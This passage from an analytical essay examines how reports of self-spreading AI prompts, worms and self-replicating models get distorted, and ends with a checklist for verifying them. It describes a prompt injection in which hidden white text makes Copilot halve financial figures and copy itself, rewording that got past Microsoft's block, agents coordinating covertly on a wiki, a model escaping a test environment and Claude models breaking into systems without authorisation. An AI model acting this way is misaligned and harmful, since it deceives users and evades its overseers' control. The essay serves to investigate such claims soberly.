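| Training taught the agent to do it | A visit straight to the channel, with no search or link beforehand, and more such visits by later versions of the model | Outside the investigation | No public transcripts |
| A person told the agent to do it | An instruction in the agent's prompt | None reported beyond the task itself | No public prompts |
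| The text led its reader to copy it | The text or a variant in what the agent writes next, and much less copying in reruns without the request to pass it on | Not tested | Not tested |

The wiki host's server logs, if they survive, could help with the first two rows by showing whether an address had opened a page before posting the same answer elsewhere on the site. However, many agents may have shared an address, and a request for a page doesn't show what the model did with it. Von Arx and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers can look for unusual mistakes that appear in several agents' answers.

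Testing the remaining rows requires access to the models. To test the training explanation, OpenAI could give an early and a late version of the model the same timed task, with no mention of the wiki, and compare how often each visits it. Testing the last row requires the rerun test described earlier. Outsiders can't do this for most of the July agents. OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and had blocked its own researchers from using it.

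## How selection and hype distort the set of reports

Few readers see logs like those from the Hugging Face attack. Most learn about a case from a headline, a screenshot or a company's blog, after several people have decided it was worth publishing. Those people favour cases that look autonomous, so published reports overrepresent such cases.

### From event to report

Users usually make the first selection, and someone whose agent writes many routine summaries and one manifesto will share the manifesto. Security companies sell protection against the threats they announce, so they have a reason to publish early, even when their findings are correct. Researchers whose worm fails to spread have much less to write about than those whose worm succeeds. Editors then choose among the reports they receive, and they are unlikely to cover an agent that repeated a strange sentence because its owner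 told it to.

Suppose the same odd text turns up in several AI systems in 1,000 separate episodes. Twenty are autonomous propagation. Another 180 only look autonomous, for instance because someone scripted the posts or because similar models wrote the same thing. The other 800 look like ordinary copying. People report 50% of the 200 episodes that look autonomous and 5% of the rest.

| Episodes | Number | Share that people report | Reports |
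|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Look autonomous but aren't | 180 | 50% | 90 |
| Look like ordinary copying | 800 | 5% | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 14% | 140 |

Even if nobody in the example lies, a reader who goes by appearances would think that 100 of the 140 reports (71%) describe autonomous propagation. Only 10 of the 140 (about 7%) do, and the share among all the episodes is 2%.

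The selection in the table doesn't make any single alarming report less credible, because one in ten of the autonomous-looking episodes is real and so is one in ten of the reports about them. But imitations may well attract more attention than real cases, since a person who invents a post can make it as striking as they like. If people reported only a quarter of the real cases but still half of the imitations, the share of real cases among the alarming reports would fall from 10% to about 5%.

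The number of reports also depends on how many people are looking for them. Thousands of people began watching AI agents for strange behaviour when Moltbook opened, so a rise in reports at that time would be weak evidence that more text was spreading.

### Viral screenshots

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, checked the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication, which were among the images that made Moltbook famous. In a post that 9to5Mac reprinted, he reported that two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps and that the third showed "a post that doesn't exist". Reason (2026) adds that one of the agents had proposed a language for AI agents, and that its owner was marketing an app for messages between AIs. The *New York Post* had run a headline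 about bots plotting humanity's downfall.

A link to a marketer suggests a motive but doesn't show who wrote the post. The agent's owner may have typed it, told the agent to write it, or only mentioned the product in the agent's instructions. According to The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, Stewart thought that people had written or at least directed some of the viral posts. It's also uncertain whether the missing post ever existed, because its author could have deleted it after somebody took a screenshot. Reason wrote only that it "may have never existed".

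Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped spread another such post, an appeal for spaces where people couldn't read what agents said to each other. He shared screenshots of it and called what was happening on Moltbook the most incredible thing of its kind he had seen recently. According to Business Today (2026), *MIT Technology Review* later found that a person pretending to be a bot had written the appeal.

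Even if all these images had been genuine, they would have been poor evidence of contagion, because a screenshot of a request doesn't show that another agent acted on it.

### A laboratory program mistaken for a threat

In August 2025, the antivirus company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used a language model to write its attack scripts as it ran. In its press release of 27 August, ESET (2025) said it considered PromptLock a proof of concept but that the threat was "very real". CyberScoop reports that ESET knew nothing about the code's origin except that a user in the United States had uploaded it.

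The code came from New York University. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and his colleagues had built it to demonstrate that a language model could carry out a whole attack. ESET had found a sample on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. According to NYU Tandon, ESET learned where the code came from two days after its announcement. In an update dated 3 September, a week after the press release, ESET maintained that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

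ESET described the program fairly carefully, but others retold the story with less care. Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project*, an article correcting the mistake, gets the program's name wrong and says ESET had announced finding it "in the wild". A file's presence on VirusTotal shows only that somebody uploaded it. In the 1990s, the WildList's compilers guarded against this sort of error by requiring samples from actual incidents.

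PromptLock wouldn't have been a case of contagion even if criminals had used it. ESET used "autonomously" to describe how the program chooses between stealing files and encrypting them, and its press release summary doesn't mention spread between computers. A search for "autonomous AI malware" will turn up many cases like this, in which software makes a decision without a person but doesn't copy itself.

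### Three demonstrations and their headlines

In June, July and October 2026, researchers published three demonstrations that the press described as AI worms or self-replicating AI. They differ in what spreads and in how much a person has to do.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a worm, built by a team led from the University of Toronto, that uses a language model to work out how to break into each machine it finds. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common flaws. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Its longest chains reached seven generations, so it could clearly spread through several successive hops without help. According to an appendix, the model ran on a shared pool of computing power in the main runs, and the researchers tested separately whether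 the worm could host a model on captured machines.

*A new AI-powered computer worm* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, reported that the worm broke into nearly three-quarters of the machines. The paper does give a figure of 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to come from dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm identified. This small error matters much less than the planted flaws. Because the researchers chose how vulnerable the network would be, neither percentage estimates how much of a real company's network the worm would capture.

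Goldman's headline said the worm could prove to be "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares". Well down the page, she quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, who pointed out that real companies have monitoring and other defences that could change the outcome dramatically. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, announced that self-replicating AI viruses "are here", although he was describing a prototype. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* is clearer about the worm's limits. Only 44% of its individual attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded. Most failures came from mistakes in writing the attack, and the worm compensated by making many attempts in parallel. It used flaws that were already public rather than discovering new ones.

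The Copilot worm is closer to contagious prompts because it copies text. On 28 July, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy described how to hide instructions in a Word document in small white letters. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, discards the colour and size before passing the text to its model, so the model receives text that the user can't see. In Måløy's demonstration, the instructions made Copilot halve the figures in a financial report and copy the hidden text into the new file. Willison (2026) quotes Måløy's explanation that the new file can then infect others without the original document present.

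Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, wrote that the attack could spread on its own, but three sentences later described someone using the infected document as a source. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* says the attack doesn't spread on its own, because each hop requires someone to draft or edit with Copilot again while the infected file is in the model's context. Måløy reports that the file can be in the context without the user having attached it. As with the email worm Morris II, a person has to act at each hop but may not know they are passing anything on.

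Microsoft blocked the original wording and later upgraded the model, but Måløy reworded the instructions and they worked again. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* warned in its headline that the worm could "cause havoc". *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* (2026), on the blog of the security company Gridinsoft, was one of the more restrained accounts. It notes that Måløy's report contains no public evidence of attacks on real organisations, and that he hadn't shown that merely opening or sharing a document would activate the instructions. A company's commercial interest therefore doesn't reliably predict what it writes about a particular case.

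On 12 October, Anthropic published a report on whether AI models could copy themselves to cheap devices without a data centre. A typical headline was ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026). The most detailed press account, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, describes separate tests of parts of the process. In one, the small model Qwen3.5-9B set up the software for running a model on eight of nine types of hardware. In another, an agent moved through a network of eight simulated Android devices that the researchers had left open to anyone who connected.

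The agent in the network test ran on GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters. It reached all eight devices in four out of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 was far too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. On each device it reached, the agent installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. None of the other open-weight models completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. So no model in this test copied itself, and the test didn't show that the installed models could continue the spread.

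The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters story, states that GLM-5.2 and stronger models managed "end-to-end replication" in simplified tests, but doesn't mention that GLM-5.2 installed a different model. It also gives smart ovens as an example of a vulnerable device, but Tom's Hardware lists no oven among the tested hardware. The Tom's Hardware headline also mentions self-improvement, but the article describes no test of it. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* includes the most important caveat, Anthropic's statement that no fully autonomous replicator exists today.

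The "soon" in these headlines comes from Anthropic's projection that, if AI models keep improving at their historical rate, one with around 30 billion parameters could be capable enough by the end of 2026. The devices would still be very slow. Anthropic estimates that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a new host at the speed of the cheap television boxes in its tests. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's summary that the number of copies might double in a matter of days.

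| Demonstration | What it copied | Where it ran | What a person had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto worm | A program that uses a language model | 33 isolated machines with planted flaws | Start it |
| Copilot worm | A prompt | Word documents | Use Copilot with an infected document in its context, at every hop |
| Anthropic's network test | A small model's weights, which a larger model installed | Eight simulated devices with an open connection | Start it and run the larger model elsewhere |

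Of the three, only the Copilot worm is a self-replicating prompt, and it is also the only one that needs a person at every hop. If articles call all three "AI worms", a reader can easily merge them and conclude that researchers have shown a self-replicating prompt that spreads without human help. *AgentWorm* came closer to showing this in its laboratory tests of OpenClaw, but those tests received none of these headlines.

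### One wiki in three database entries

Mistakes also enter the databases that researchers use to count incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news about AI incidents and hazards. The monitor has at least three entries for DSEWiki, the German wiki where OpenAI's agents left messages in May and June 2026. All three have summaries marked as AI-generated.

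| Entry | When the activity happened | Size | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* | From May 2023 | Over 15,000 edits | The wiki |
| OECD, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* | Spring 2024 | Over 15,000 edits | The wiki |
| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* | No date in the summary | Over 18,000 messages | The wiki and the attack on Hugging Face |

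Anyone who counted the entries would find three takeovers of German wikis, and a plot by year would show agents organising on public websites in 2023 and again in 2024, which would look like the start of a long trend. The difference between edits and messages makes it harder for software to recognise the entries as duplicates. The third entry also presents the wiki and the attack as the work of one group of agents. OpenAI ran the agents in both cases, but there is no public evidence that the same agents took part in both.

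The monitor includes demonstrations as well as attacks. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) records PromptLock and correctly states that nobody had used it maliciously. A graph of total entries would not distinguish demonstrations like this from attacks.

### The Good Times virus

Reports of contagion can multiply even when there is no contagion. In late 1994, email users began warning one another about a virus called Good Times. According to the warnings, a message with that title would wipe the hard disk of anyone who read it and, in some versions, send itself to the victim's contacts. No such virus existed, but people forwarded the warnings to friends, colleagues and mailing lists for years.

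The Good Times warning spread because people deliberately passed it on, wanting to help. An investigator who counted mentions of Good Times would have seen rapid growth and might have mistaken it for an outbreak. Asking for a copy of the virus would have exposed the mistake, since nobody had the message that the warning described.

The same could easily happen with an alarming prompt. Owners might warn each other about it and tell their agents to watch for it, and the agents might then post warnings of their own. Within a day, a search could find the prompt's name in posts from hundreds of accounts that had never received the prompt itself. In 1994, experts could reassure people that reading a plain-text email couldn't run a program. But an agent can act on text just by reading it, so a warning about a dangerous prompt is plausible enough that somebody has to obtain the text and test it.

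### Hidden cases and exaggerated corrections

The set of reports also leaves out some real cases. Anthropic searched its records in July 2026 after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. A fourth incident came to light later, and Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

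These were break-ins, not cases of contagious text, but they left evidence in a company's own files that nobody noticed until someone had a reason to look. The wider search began with signs of internet access, so it could have missed a prompt that agents passed to one another on an internal system. A company that does find something may also not announce it, as reportedly happened with DSEWiki.

In the example of 1,000 episodes, suppose ten of the 20 autonomous cases spread quietly and look like ordinary copying. People would then report only five or six of the 20 on average. The reports would greatly exaggerate how common autonomous propagation is among the episodes and still miss most of the real cases, so a reader can't correct for both problems just by trusting every report less.

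Corrections can also go too far, partly because articles that expose hoaxes attract readers too. Stewart introduced his findings by saying "a lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake", but he had checked three images, chosen because they were the most viral. They are good evidence about viral images but provide very little about the rest of the forum. A Business Today headline claimed that Moltbook wasn't AI talking to itself, but a later study of more than 10,000 agents found that most of the posting was automated. Stewart himself told The Verge that scheming by AI systems was real and that people should care about it.

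Tom's Hardware's scepticism about Anthropic's report has a similar weakness. The article calculates that infecting two million devices at 28 hours each would take about 6,300 "agent-years", and suggests that this could mean years of waiting. But the agents would work at the same time. If every captured device could capture another in 28 hours, the total would pass two million after 21 doublings, or about 25 days. A much better reason for doubt is that Anthropic hasn't shown that a captured device can do this even once.

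Although people were mistaken about PromptLock, NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google later observed attackers using AI-powered malware.

### An order for checking a new report

It makes sense to start with the checks that take minutes and can end the inquiry, and to request private logs later.

1. **Find the original.** Open the paper, post or company statement that the article relies on, and note its date. Ten articles and three database entries may all describe one event.
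2. **Identify what moved.** It could be a prompt, a persona, a program or a model's weights. If nothing passed from one system to another, as with PromptLock, the report isn't about contagion.
3. **Find out where it happened.** For a laboratory test, check who planted the first copy, who chose the targets and which defences were missing.
4. **List what people did at each hop.** Include things they did without knowing that they were passing something on, such as asking Copilot for a new draft.
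5. **Look for two successive hops.** Then grade the case on the scale of evidence given earlier. The number of people who have shared a screenshot doesn't raise its grade.
6. **Try the other explanations.** Compare the dates with changes to the platform's instructions, look for scripted accounts, and give the same request to fresh copies of the model.
7. **Check who benefits.** See what the account's owner or the publisher sells, and whether the person correcting the story has examined more than a few examples. A motive is a reason to look harder at the evidence, and it doesn't settle anything alone.
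8. **Ask for the missing record.** Name the log that would decide the matter and who holds it, and ask them to preserve it.
9. **Look again after a few weeks.** ESET's correction took a week to appear, and Anthropic found its fourth incident after it had published the first three.
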